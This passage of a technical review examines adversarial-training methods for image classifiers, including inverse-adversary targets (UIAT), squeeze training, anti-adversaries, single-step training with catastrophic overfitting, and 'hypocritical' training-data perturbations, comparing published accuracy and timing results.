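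Dong and colleagues do not say whether UIAT uses a stop-gradient, and their paper does not link to code that would settle this. In the algorithm for the single-image version, they write the target as a function of the current weights and differentiate the whole loss with respect to those weights. Taken literally, this means gradients flow through the target. But authors often leave stop-gradients out of pseudocode, so the notation is weak evidence that UIAT doesn't use one.

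Whether to use a stop-gradient matters even in the two-class model. For the correctly classified input $(0.3, 0.2)$, the KL term pushes the adversary's logit up with a gradient of 0.109. Without a stop-gradient, it also pushes the inverse adversary's logit down with a gradient of 0.104. With a stop-gradient, one small weight update on the KL term alone raises the natural input's logit by 0.013 times the step size. Without one, the update still brings the outputs for the adversary and inverse adversary closer together, but it lowers the natural input's logit by 0.001 times the step size.

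Waseda and colleagues studied this problem in methods that align adversarial examples with natural images. They say the gradients of two losses conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a step that reduces one loss tends to increase the other. They started with a loss that combines a label term for the natural image, a label term for the adversarial example, and an alignment term that draws the internal features of the two images together. During training, the gradients of the label terms and the alignment term had a cosine similarity near zero, and they conflicted in over 40% of the network's parameters. Larger batches did not remove the conflict, so small samples are unlikely to be the cause.

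They then split the alignment term into its two directions. Training only the direction that moves natural features towards adversarial ones conflicted strongly with the label terms. Training only the opposite direction, by stopping the gradient on the natural side, largely removed the conflict. TRADES, which aligns output probabilities instead of features, also had negative gradient similarity in many layers.

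Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the network, though. Waseda and colleagues trace this to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. Natural and adversarial images have different statistics, and a layer that processes both uses a mixture that suits neither. A stop-gradient weakens the alignment, so the two kinds of image drift further apart and the mixture gets worse. Their remedy is to give each kind of image its own normalization layers during training. The table shows the effect of both changes on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

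| What the loss aligns | Stop-gradient | Separate normalization | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | No | No | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Features | Yes | No | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Features | No | Yes | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Features | Yes | Yes | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| Probabilities | Yes | No | 80.90% | 49.93% |
| Probabilities | No | Yes | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Probabilities | Yes | Yes | 85.62% | 48.58% |

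When the loss aligned features, the stop-gradient alone made both accuracies worse. It improved both only once the normalization layers were separate. (Across four combinations of network and dataset, the stop-gradient alone improved both accuracies in two.) The rows for probabilities are closer to UIAT, which also aligns probabilities. In those rows, adding the stop-gradient to separate normalization raised natural accuracy by 3.49 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.39, which is within the noise. Waseda and colleagues describe the full version as more robust than TRADES, but TRADES reached 48.54% robust accuracy in their tests, only 0.04 points less, so the gain is almost entirely in natural accuracy.

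These results are for natural targets, and nobody appears to have published the same measurements for inverse targets. The conflict could well be stronger in UIAT, since the inverse adversary's output is further from the adversarial output than the natural output is. UIAT also has no label term for natural images to counteract the downward push on the target. Its inverse and adversarial images may share normalization layers, which would cause the same mixing problem.

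If UIAT lets gradients through the target, the ablation of the running average is also harder to interpret, because averaging then weakens those gradients as well as smoothing the target. From epoch 75, the current output makes up only a tenth of the target and the rest is a stored constant, so the gradient through the target also shrinks to roughly a tenth. In the one-off version, this gradient disappears completely after epoch 80. The gain of 0.64 to 1.20 points attributed to averaging could then come partly from an accidental stop-gradient.

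Results with LBGAT, an earlier defence by Cui and colleagues, make this more plausible. LBGAT takes its targets from a second network that learns only from natural images, so the adversarial loss cannot worsen the classifier's natural outputs through the target. Waseda and colleagues credit much of its success to this separation, and their stop-gradient version of TRADES performs about as well (85.62% natural and 48.58% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with LBGAT's 85.50% and 49.26%). Both are close to UIAT's 85.01% and 49.11%, although neither uses inverse adversaries. UIAT's figures come from a different paper with a different training schedule, so small differences from the other two methods mean little. A fair test would train UIAT with and without a stop-gradient, and run the natural-target control with the same setting.

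## Training time and single-step training

Adversarial training is already slow, and inverse adversaries add more computation. For each batch of images, natural training needs one forward pass, which turns the images into outputs, and one backward pass, which computes gradients and takes roughly twice as long. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs eleven of each, ten to build the adversarial examples and one to update the weights.

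### Where the time goes

Dong and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with one A100 graphics card. The slowest was helper-based adversarial training (HAT). *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) proposed HAT, which trains on extra, deliberately mislabelled images to keep the decision boundary from moving too far from the natural images. The table shows the measured times next to pass counts estimated from the published algorithms, with the inverse target treated as a constant. WRN-28-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18.

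| Method | Forward passes per batch | Backward passes per batch | ResNet-18 (min/epoch) | WRN-28-10 (min/epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Standard adversarial training | 11 | 11 | not timed | not timed |
| TRADES | 12 | 12 | 2.57 | 14.13 |
| HAT | more than TRADES | more than TRADES | 4.02 | 16.88 |
| Single-image inverse training | 18 | 16 | 2.83 | 15.37 |
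| UIAT | 13 | 12 | 2.20 | 11.90 |
| One-off UIAT | 11 or 12 | 11 | 1.96 | 10.74 |

The single-image version needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its five inverse steps, plus one forward pass for the natural image's features and one for the finished inverse adversary. UIAT takes a single inverse step, and the output from that step also serves as the target. The one-off version needs an extra forward pass on the natural image until epoch 80, and almost nothing extra afterwards. HAT takes longest because it is, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes it, TRADES with an extra term for the mislabelled images.

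These counts predict the training times on the larger network well. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, UIAT should take 12.3 times as long as natural training, and it took 12.8 times as long. The one-off version should take 11.3 times as long and took 11.5, while the single-image version should take 16.7 times as long and took 16.5. On ResNet-18, UIAT took only 6.3 times as long as natural training. A natural epoch on that network takes 21 seconds, and much of that probably goes to loading data and other work that doesn't grow with the attack.

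TRADES, however, took longer than its pass count predicts. The count gives a ratio of 12, slightly below UIAT's, but TRADES took 15.2 times as long as natural training. Some TRADES code recomputes the model's output on the natural image at every attack step, although that output cannot change during the attack. This adds ten forward passes and raises the estimate to 15.3. UIAT's speed advantage over TRADES may therefore come from the code rather than the method.

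Dong and colleagues emphasize that one-off UIAT takes 51% less time than HAT on ResNet-18, but HAT is the slowest method in the table. One-off UIAT takes 24% less time than TRADES. Based on the number of passes, standard adversarial training should be faster than either version of UIAT, since UIAT needs about 12% more computation than standard training and one-off UIAT about 3% more.

Later methods that use inverse targets need more computation than UIAT. Zhang, Weng and colleagues run the network one extra time, on a copy of the inverse adversary that shows only the background. Luo and colleagues also do this extra run and add a small separate predictor.

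### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The attack accounts for most of the passes, so shortening it saves far more time than changing the target. Zhang, Weng and colleagues use ten attack steps on CIFAR but only two on ImageNet. Single-step adversarial training uses one:

$$\delta = \psi\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{CE}(p(x+\eta), y))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, and $\psi$ brings the total change back within the allowed radius. A batch then needs two forward and two backward passes instead of eleven of each. The basic step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and Dong and colleagues tested UIAT with three methods that build on it:

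- RS-FGSM starts from a random point within the radius.
- N-FGSM draws its noise from a wider range and does not clip the result back to the radius.
- GradAlign penalizes the network when its gradients at neighbouring points have different directions. The penalty is expensive because it depends on gradients that training must then differentiate again.

A one-step attack finds a damaging change only if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. Single-step training can produce a network whose loss rises close to the image but falls again before the attack reaches its full length, so the attack lands on an easy image. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured this in a network trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high under a one-step attack of 6/255 but dropped sharply under one of 2/255. An iterated attack can find the high-loss region that the long step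 skips.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline late in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with frequent checkpoints, most of the drop occurred within 75 batches. Natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, and the network stayed robust to the one-step attack, so nothing in the training loop showed a problem.

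Pan also examined why training does not recover. He measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from the running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back to the robust ones.

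Some of the failed attacks accidentally produce inverse adversaries, which lower the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples. A few appear before the collapse, and they become more common when it happens. The paper proposes a penalty that discourages them.

### Adding the inverse target

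Dong and colleagues leave the one-step attack unchanged and add UIAT's KL term to the training loss, again with class-universal perturbations. To save time, they build these perturbations without the feature term. By their count, the method adds three forward passes and one backward pass per batch.

That count is too high for the average batch in the experiments. RS-FGSM needs only two passes of each kind, so the additions would increase its computation by more than 80%, but its time per epoch rose by only 26%. The experiments used the one-off version, so the count probably applies only to the single epoch that makes inverse adversaries, or to full UIAT.

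The table gives CIFAR-10 results without and with the one-off inverse target. Each network trained and faced AutoAttack at the same radius.

| Method | AutoAttack, 6/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 10/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 56.36% → 58.21% | 48.24% → 49.84% | 41.54% → 42.77% | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| RS-FGSM | 55.28% → 55.85% | 46.15% → 46.31% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 32.4 → 40.7 |
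| GradAlign | 55.25% → 55.46% | 46.57% → 46.74% | 39.85% → 39.56% | 96.0 → 107.8 |

Only N-FGSM improves by more than a point, and it does so at all three radii. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained each of these methods three times on CIFAR-10. Across those runs, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.41 points for N-FGSM, 0.62 for GradAlign and 5.33 for RS-FGSM. The training settings differ from those of Dong and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but N-FGSM's gain of 1.60 points at 8/255 is probably real. The gains of 0.16 for RS-FGSM and 0.17 for GradAlign at that radius are too small to distinguish from chance, and so is GradAlign's loss of 0.29 at 10/255.

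Natural accuracy improved more consistently, rising by 0.87 to 2.65 points in all nine comparisons. At 8/255, it went from 80.29% to 81.85% with N-FGSM and from 80.17% to 82.31% with GradAlign. For GradAlign, the inverse target therefore seems to improve accuracy on ordinary images but have little effect on robustness.

The extra time for N-FGSM is 8.9 seconds per epoch, or 18%. The baseline times are less reliable than they look, because N-FGSM took about 50% longer than RS-FGSM even though both need the same number of passes. In Pan and Yao's shared codebase, the two methods' training times differ by only 2%.

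### Why the inverse target does not stop the collapse

At 10/255, adding the inverse target to RS-FGSM raises natural accuracy from 86.32% to 88.29%, but robust accuracy is 0.00% with or without it.

The added KL term compares the network's outputs on the one-step adversarial example and the inverse adversary. A collapsed network is already confident and correct on the first, because the one-step attack no longer works, and it should be confident and correct on the second too. The KL divergence is then small, so the term provides little pressure to restore robustness. The method does not test the network between those two points, where an iterated attack finds its errors.

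The inverse adversary may also be unreliable in a collapsed network. Teymourian and colleagues found that a single step of 6/255 against the gradient, which should make an image easier to classify, also made accuracy drop sharply. UIAT builds its perturbations with single steps of 4/255, which could overshoot in the same way.

A simpler possible explanation for the 0.00% is that the network lost its robustness before training used any inverse adversaries. The one-off version switches to inverse targets only at epoch 80, and in Pan's experiments plain FGSM collapsed in epochs 19 to 21. RS-FGSM may have collapsed at a similar point. The result still shows that the one-off version does not protect against collapse, but it is weaker evidence about full UIAT, which uses inverse adversaries from the start.

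Full UIAT would probably not reliably prevent collapse in single-step training, judging by results with a related loss. Pan built a single-step method with two loss terms that pull the outputs on natural and adversarial images together. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without further protection. The method uses natural images rather than inverse adversaries as targets, but these failures show that aligning outputs does not by itself keep single-step training stable.

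### Choosing a method

For ten-step training, UIAT is faster than the single-image version, which took 29% longer per epoch on ResNet-18, but it is no faster than standard adversarial training. The one-off version takes 11% less time than UIAT, not counting any tuning of its switching epoch.

Of the three single-step methods, N-FGSM is the only one for which the published results justify adding an inverse target to gain robustness. At 8/255, N-FGSM with an inverse target scores slightly higher under AutoAttack than ten-step UIAT (49.84% vs. 49.11%), although its natural accuracy is about three points lower. No single-step study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test. Pan and Yao compare 21 methods, including two versions of ten-step-style PGD training, but none uses an inverse target.

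Their benchmark does offer alternatives with better evidence. All of the results below are averages over three runs of 100 epochs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 2,647 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
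| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved during earlier iterations, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. LIET gains 2.2 points over N-FGSM and takes 34% more time, while UIAT gains 1.6 points and takes 18% more. The two trade-offs are similar, but LIET's figures come from repeated runs and its advantage also holds on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. LIET and FGSM-PGI are therefore better starting points for a new single-step project than N-FGSM with an inverse target, which is best treated as an experiment.

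That experiment should include weight averaging. In the benchmark, PGD training scored 6.2 points higher under AutoAttack with weight averaging than without it, and took about 1% longer. The single-step methods in the benchmark also use it, along with label smoothing, which replaces the hard label with a softer one. An inverse target also softens the label, so its benefit may overlap with that of these two techniques. The useful comparison is between N-FGSM with and without the inverse target, using both techniques and several training runs of each version.

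Any single-step run also needs a separate check for collapse. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch adds about 10% to the computation. Pan uses this check to reset the weights to their running average when robust accuracy drops. With the reset, his method avoided collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. The reset failed with plain FGSM, where the average eventually drifts as well, so it may not work for RS-FGSM at 10/255. A shorter attack can miss a collapse. During one of Pan's collapses, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

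## Other ways to train with loss-lowering perturbations, and when they do harm

UIAT uses the inverse adversary only to supply a target for the attacked image. Another method pulls the model's outputs on the inverse adversary and the adversarial image towards each other, and a third trains directly on the inverse adversary with its label. An attacker can also plant such images in the training data before training starts. The search for the image is much the same in each case, but whether the image helps or harms robustness depends on where it enters the training process.

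### Squeeze training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call inverse adversaries "collaborative examples" and build them using cross-entropy without UIAT's feature term. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, 100 steps of size 1/255 reduced the average loss on CIFAR-10 test images from about 0.2 to almost zero. Zero loss was harder to reach on adversarially trained networks, which fits the earlier argument that small gradients limit helpful perturbations as well as harmful ones.

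Li and colleagues first trained a network without any adversarial examples. Its loss was the cross-entropy on the natural image plus a KL term between the outputs on the inverse adversary and the natural image. Its accuracy under PGD was far above the roughly 0% of ordinary training, probably because the KL term penalizes outputs that change when the pixels change, which also weakens attacks. The network was still considerably less robust than one trained on adversarial examples with TRADES, and its robust accuracy declined after epoch 80.

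The full method, squeeze training, uses both:

$$L_{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x',\,x''} \ell_{reg}\big(p(x'), p(x'')\big)$$

Both $x'$ and $x''$ must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the natural image and satisfy $p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x'')$, so that $x'$ is an inverse adversary and $x''$ is an adversarial example. Without this condition, the search could return two adversarial examples, and matching their outputs would achieve little. The function $\ell_{reg}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Li and colleagues tried three measures and found that the symmetric KL divergence, which averages the divergence in both directions, worked best.

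One search finds both images:

1. Make two copies of the natural image and add faint random noise to each.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of the natural image and both copies. Take the one with the highest loss as the adversarial example and the one with the lowest as the inverse adversary.
3. Compute $\ell_{reg}$ between the network's outputs on these two.
4. Move each of the two by one signed gradient step that increases $\ell_{reg}$, and project it back into the allowed radius.
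5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then select the pair once more and use it in the training loss.

The label determines which image counts as adversarial, but the gradient steps only increase the difference between the outputs. Li and colleagues found that when their search and their training loss used different measures, the network did better under 20-step PGD but worse under stronger attacks. UIAT has a partial mismatch of this kind because its attack leaves out the KL term, which is a reason to trust its AutoAttack results more than its PGD results.

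Unlike a one-way target, squeeze training also trains the network's output on the inverse adversary. In the earlier two-class model, with a radius of 0.1 for both searches and the correctly classified input $(0.3, 0.2)$, the symmetric KL divergence pushes the adversarial logit up with a gradient of 0.146 and the inverse adversary's logit down with a gradient of 0.138. UIAT with a stop-gradient would only push the adversarial logit up. The downward push could make the network less confident everywhere, but squeeze training, unlike UIAT, has a label term on the natural image to counter it.

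Squeeze training gives both searches the full radius of 8/255, so its two images can differ by up to 16/255 at a pixel, compared with 12/255 in UIAT. Few pairs differ by that much at every pixel. Li and colleagues found that the two perturbations point in opposite directions at the first step but end up roughly 90° apart, with the angle varying more on robust networks. If every pixel is at the edge of the radius, two perturbations at right angles have the same value at half of the pixels. A linear model, in which the two perturbations stay exactly opposite, therefore overstates the distance between the images.

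The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, averaged over seven runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.78% / 47.63% | 57.27% / 24.60% | 89.21% / 45.96% |
| TRADES | 82.41% / 49.37% | 57.94% / 24.71% | 90.20% / 49.51% |
| MART | 80.70% / 47.49% | 55.03% / 25.13% | 88.70% / 44.98% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% / 50.50% | 58.44% / 25.61% | 90.68% / 50.54% |

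Squeeze training gains between 0.90 and 1.13 points over TRADES under AutoAttack. The 95% confidence intervals for both methods are at most ±0.16 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is smaller, 0.60 points, on a larger network (WRN-34-10). With 500,000 additional images, a WRN-28-10 reached 60.75% with squeeze training, compared with 59.54% for the same setup with a TRADES-style loss.

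Li and colleagues also ran a kind of control experiment that UIAT lacks. They gave TRADES the same three measures of difference as squeeze training, varied the weight of the alignment term in both, and plotted robust accuracy against natural accuracy. The squeeze-training curve was higher for every measure, so giving the alignment term more weight does not reproduce the gain. More computation does not reproduce it either. TRADES reached 49.76% with twice as many attack steps and 49.47% with two attacked copies of each image.

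This is the best evidence in the literature that an inverse adversary adds something that a larger weight on the natural target can't. But it applies to squeeze training, which also removes the natural image from the alignment term, so the comparison changes two things at once. TRADES also produces some inverse adversaries. Li and colleagues found that some of the images from its attack had a lower loss than the natural image, although their share was always below half and shrank during training.

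Dong and colleagues call UIAT more efficient and more robust than a concurrent method that fits the description of squeeze training. The published ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 don't support the claim about robustness. Squeeze training reached 50.50% robust accuracy, 1.13 points above TRADES in its own paper, while UIAT reached 49.11%, 0.23 points above TRADES in its own paper. UIAT has higher natural accuracy (85.01% vs. 83.10%) and needs less computation, since squeeze training searches for two images per training image. Li and colleagues argue that the two searches can run in parallel, but that saves time only if the graphics card has spare capacity. With half as many steps, squeeze training came close to UIAT on both measures, with 84.37% natural and 49.52% robust accuracy.

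### Training on easier versions of some images

The inverse adversary can also serve as a training input. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, train on it with the image's label and call it an anti-adversary. (The "anti-adversary layer" in Alfarra, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, is something else, a defence that perturbs images at test time and needs no training.)

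Mislabelled images give the clearest reason to use loss-lowering perturbations. If a dog picture is labelled "cat", an attack moves it even further from "cat", and training on the result pushes the network harder to learn the wrong label. An anti-adversary lowers the loss on "cat", so the image has less influence on the weights. *Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2023), an extended version of the work, describes this as "anti-regularization" that offsets the excessive regularization of standard adversarial training.

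Their theory concerns a different benefit, fairness between classes. It assumes two classes with Gaussian distributions, centred at $+\eta$ and $-\eta$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and a linear classifier. One class has $K$ times the standard deviation of the other, so the classifier makes more errors on it. Earlier work by Xu and colleagues had proved that adversarial training with the same radius for both classes widens this gap. Zhou and colleagues give the easy class a radius of $\varepsilon$ and the hard class a radius of $\rho\varepsilon$. They prove that raising $\rho$ reduces the natural and robust errors of the hard class and increases those of the easy class, provided that

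$$K < \exp\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the easy class. The same holds if the easy class gets anti-adversarial perturbations.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The class centres are $-2$ and $+2$, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1. If attacks move both classes 0.2 towards each other, the best boundary stays at 0, and each class has an error of 2.3% on natural data. If instead the negative class moves 0.2 away from the boundary and the positive class moves 0.2 towards it, the centres seen in training are $-2.2$ and $1.8$, and the best boundary is their midpoint, $-0.2$. The error on natural data is then 1.4% for the positive class and 3.6% for the negative class.

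Adversarial perturbations alone could put the boundary in the same place, for example with a radius of 0.2 for the negative class and 0.6 for the positive one. Anti-adversaries put it there with smaller changes, which is the efficiency that Zhou and colleagues claim. But moving the boundary reduces errors in one class by adding them in the other, and in this example the average error rises from 2.3% to 2.5%. The theory shows that the direction of a perturbation can control fairness, but not that anti-adversaries make a neural network more robust.

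Zhou and colleagues prove similar results for classes of unequal size and for a class with some flipped labels. They then leave the choice of direction to a small second network. For each image $x$, with adversarial example $\hat{x}$ and anti-adversary $\check{x}$, the training loss is

$$\alpha_x \big[\ell(p(x), y) + \lambda\, \ell(p(x), p(\hat{x}))\big] + \beta_x\, \ell(p(\check{x}), y), \qquad \alpha_x + \beta_x = 1$$

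The first part resembles TRADES, and the second is ordinary training on the easier image. The second network computes the weights $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$ from six numbers:

- the image's loss
- its margin
- the size of the loss gradient at the outputs
- the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain it is
- the share of training images in its class
- the average loss of its class

The ideal weights are 0 or 1, but the second network can also mix the two directions. To train this network, the method makes a trial update of the classifier and measures its loss on 300 correctly labelled images per class. It then adjusts the second network to reduce that loss and updates the classifier using the new weights.

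The radius also varies, either by class, using a rule from Xu and colleagues, or by gradient. The gradient-based version multiplies 8/255 by 0.9 plus a term that grows with the size of the image's loss gradient. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, so they get the strongest anti-adversarial perturbations.

The table shows errors on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network under a ten-step attack. FRL is the fairness method of Xu and colleagues.

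| Method | Natural error | Robust error | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, strong alignment | 19.6% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| FRL, both components | 17.0% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| Mixed training, gradient-based radius | 14.6% | 28.6% | 48.1% |
| Mixed training, class-based radius | 13.9% | 29.3% | 44.4% |

A robust error of 28.6% means a robust accuracy of 71.4%, which is implausibly high. Li and colleagues reached only 63.55% under PGD with a larger network and 500,000 additional images. Zhou and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, so the ten-step attack may have failed on their network.

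The baselines are also inconsistent. TRADES has a robust error of 49.3% on clean CIFAR-10 but only 37.4% when 20% of the training labels are wrong, and wrong labels are unlikely to make a network that much more robust. Zhou and colleagues copied the clean-data baselines from Xu and colleagues, so the two figures may come from different evaluations. With the wrong labels, mixed training has a robust error of 28.5%, which is 8.9 points lower than TRADES, compared with 20.7 points lower on clean data.

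The fairness result is also weaker than it looks from the worst-class column. With the class-based radius, the worst class has a robust error 15.1 points above the average, compared with 16.8 points for FRL and 28.3 for TRADES. Most of the worst-class improvement over FRL therefore comes from the lower average error, which is the doubtful figure.

In the ablation, almost the whole gain came from the anti-adversaries. Varying only the radius lowered the robust error from 57.6% to 51.9%. Using both adversarial and anti-adversarial perturbations with one fixed radius lowered it to 28.7%, and varying the radius as well gave 29.3%. This gain needs to be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it. The second network's choices are easier to believe because they match the theory. It gave most mislabelled images anti-adversarial perturbations and used adversarial ones more often for hard classes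 than for easy ones.

### Training against underconfidence

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "inverse adversarial example", for a different kind of image, one that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. The paper aims to improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. These images expose underconfidence in correct answers, unlike ordinary attacks, which expose overconfidence in wrong ones.

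The search minimizes the cross-entropy on the correct label plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes. This sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and ten classes, the correct class has a probability of 25% and every other class has 8.3%. If the network initially gives the correct class 90%, the search raises the loss on the correct label, which is the opposite of what an inverse adversary does. The search lowers the loss only for images whose correct class starts below 25%.

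Cheng and colleagues measure calibration with a signed score that is negative when the network is underconfident. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the search with a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255) produced a score of $-0.69$, which a network with 95% accuracy and 26% confidence would have. The images had little effect on other networks, which scored between 0.02 and 0.07.

Of the training methods compared, training on images from the underconfidence attack with their correct labels made a network the most resistant to that attack. It also gave some protection against PGD, which makes sense because most of the images are mild loss-raising perturbations. Adding ordinary adversarial examples brought robustness to about the level of standard adversarial training and kept calibration good under the underconfidence attack. The evidence is thin because the results appear only in plots, the preprint's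 two tables comparing the training methods contain no numbers, and there is no AutoAttack test. The work is useful for calibration but provides little evidence about inverse adversaries in UIAT's sense.

### Loss-lowering changes planted in the training data

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, study a case where loss-lowering changes clearly do harm. An attacker slightly alters the images before training, leaving the labels correct, to make adversarial training produce a network that isn't robust. A company might do this to data it has to release but doesn't want competitors to use. Tao and colleagues call loss-lowering changes "hypocritical" because they make the data look easier to learn.

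Their data model has two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and two kinds of features:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ has mean $y$, and each of the $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. Many weak features together predict the class well, even though each one is a weak predictor alone. The natural classifier, which is the best one when there is no attack, therefore uses all the features, with weights $[1, \eta, \dots, \eta]$. The robust classifier ignores the weak features and has weights $[1, 0, \dots, 0]$.

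An attacker with a radius of $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ can shift the average of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that it points to the wrong class. For example, with $\eta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and 300 weak features, the natural classifier is correct less than 0.01% of the time under attack, while the robust classifier is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

Adversarial training finds the robust classifier on clean data because its attack can move each feature by 0.2. This leaves no usable information in a weak feature with an average of 0.1, while the strong feature keeps most of its value. In general, adversarial training ignores a feature if the size of its average is no larger than the training radius. The table applies this rule to the two kinds of planted change and gives the averages in the direction of the correct class.

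| Training data | Strong feature | Weak features | Left of the weak features after the training attack | Classifier learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | Robust |
| Planted adversarial changes | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | Robust |
| Planted hypocritical changes | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Natural |

The second row illustrates the theorem that planted adversarial perturbations, which shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, are harmless. As long as $\eta/2 \le \varepsilon < 1/2$, the training attack can still reach the shifted weak features but not the strong one, so adversarial training with radius $\varepsilon$ still gives the robust classifier.

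Hypocritical perturbations shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ towards the correct class instead. The training attack uses its whole radius to undo this shift, which returns the features to their original averages of 1 and 0.1. The network in effect trains on clean data with no attack, so it learns the natural classifier. Tao and colleagues prove that a training radius of $\varepsilon + \eta$ restores the robust classifier in this model, and that any smaller radius leaves all the weak features in use. For any data distribution, a radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough, because a search that wide around an altered image covers every point within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

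Tao and colleagues made the perturbations with a network adversarially trained for ten epochs at a radius of 2/255. They altered every training image by up to 8/255 and then ran standard adversarial training at 8/255 on a new ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy, clean → hypocritical | AutoAttack accuracy, clean → hypocritical |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% → 18.74% |
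| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% → 12.53% |

Natural accuracy rose on all four datasets while robust accuracy fell, so someone who checked only natural accuracy would think the altered data was better. The theory predicts both changes, since the weak features help on natural images but fail under attack. The perturbations also lowered robust accuracy in five other network types, including a WRN-28-10, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 53.91% to 41.07%.

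Adversarial perturbations can still do some harm on real images. On SVHN, perturbations from the same source network reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 50.50% to 42.48%. They did less damage than the hypocritical ones on every dataset where Tao and colleagues compared the two.

A larger training radius also helped in practice. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 14/255 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 35.44% to 48.63% but lowered natural accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%. Mixing in clean images also reduced the harm. When 80% of the training images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% when all of them were clean.

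### Why this does not refute UIAT

UIAT and the attacker in Tao and colleagues both perturb images to lower the loss, but UIAT's training attack starts from the natural image and can use the full radius. That attacker plants its changes in the training images, so the training attack has to use its radius to get back to the natural image.

In UIAT, both the label and the target usually push the network to raise the correct class's score on the attacked image. In the data model, attacking clean data gives a positively weighted weak feature an average of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ in the direction of the correct class. The network can then raise the score by lowering that feature's weight, which moves it towards the robust classifier. On the hypocritical data, the average after the attack is $0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1$, so the same push raises the weight. A more confident target makes the push stronger, but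 the training input determines whether the weight rises or falls.

UIAT's perturbation also changes as the model changes. If the network stops using a weak feature, that feature no longer affects the inverse adversary's output or the target. A planted perturbation, by contrast, stays in the data, so using the feature continues to lower the loss.

On CIFAR-10, UIAT achieves higher natural and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. If inverse targets acted like hypocritical data, natural accuracy would rise but robust accuracy would fall. The running average contributes to the robustness gain, so this comparison can't rule out a small harmful effect from the inverse adversaries themselves.

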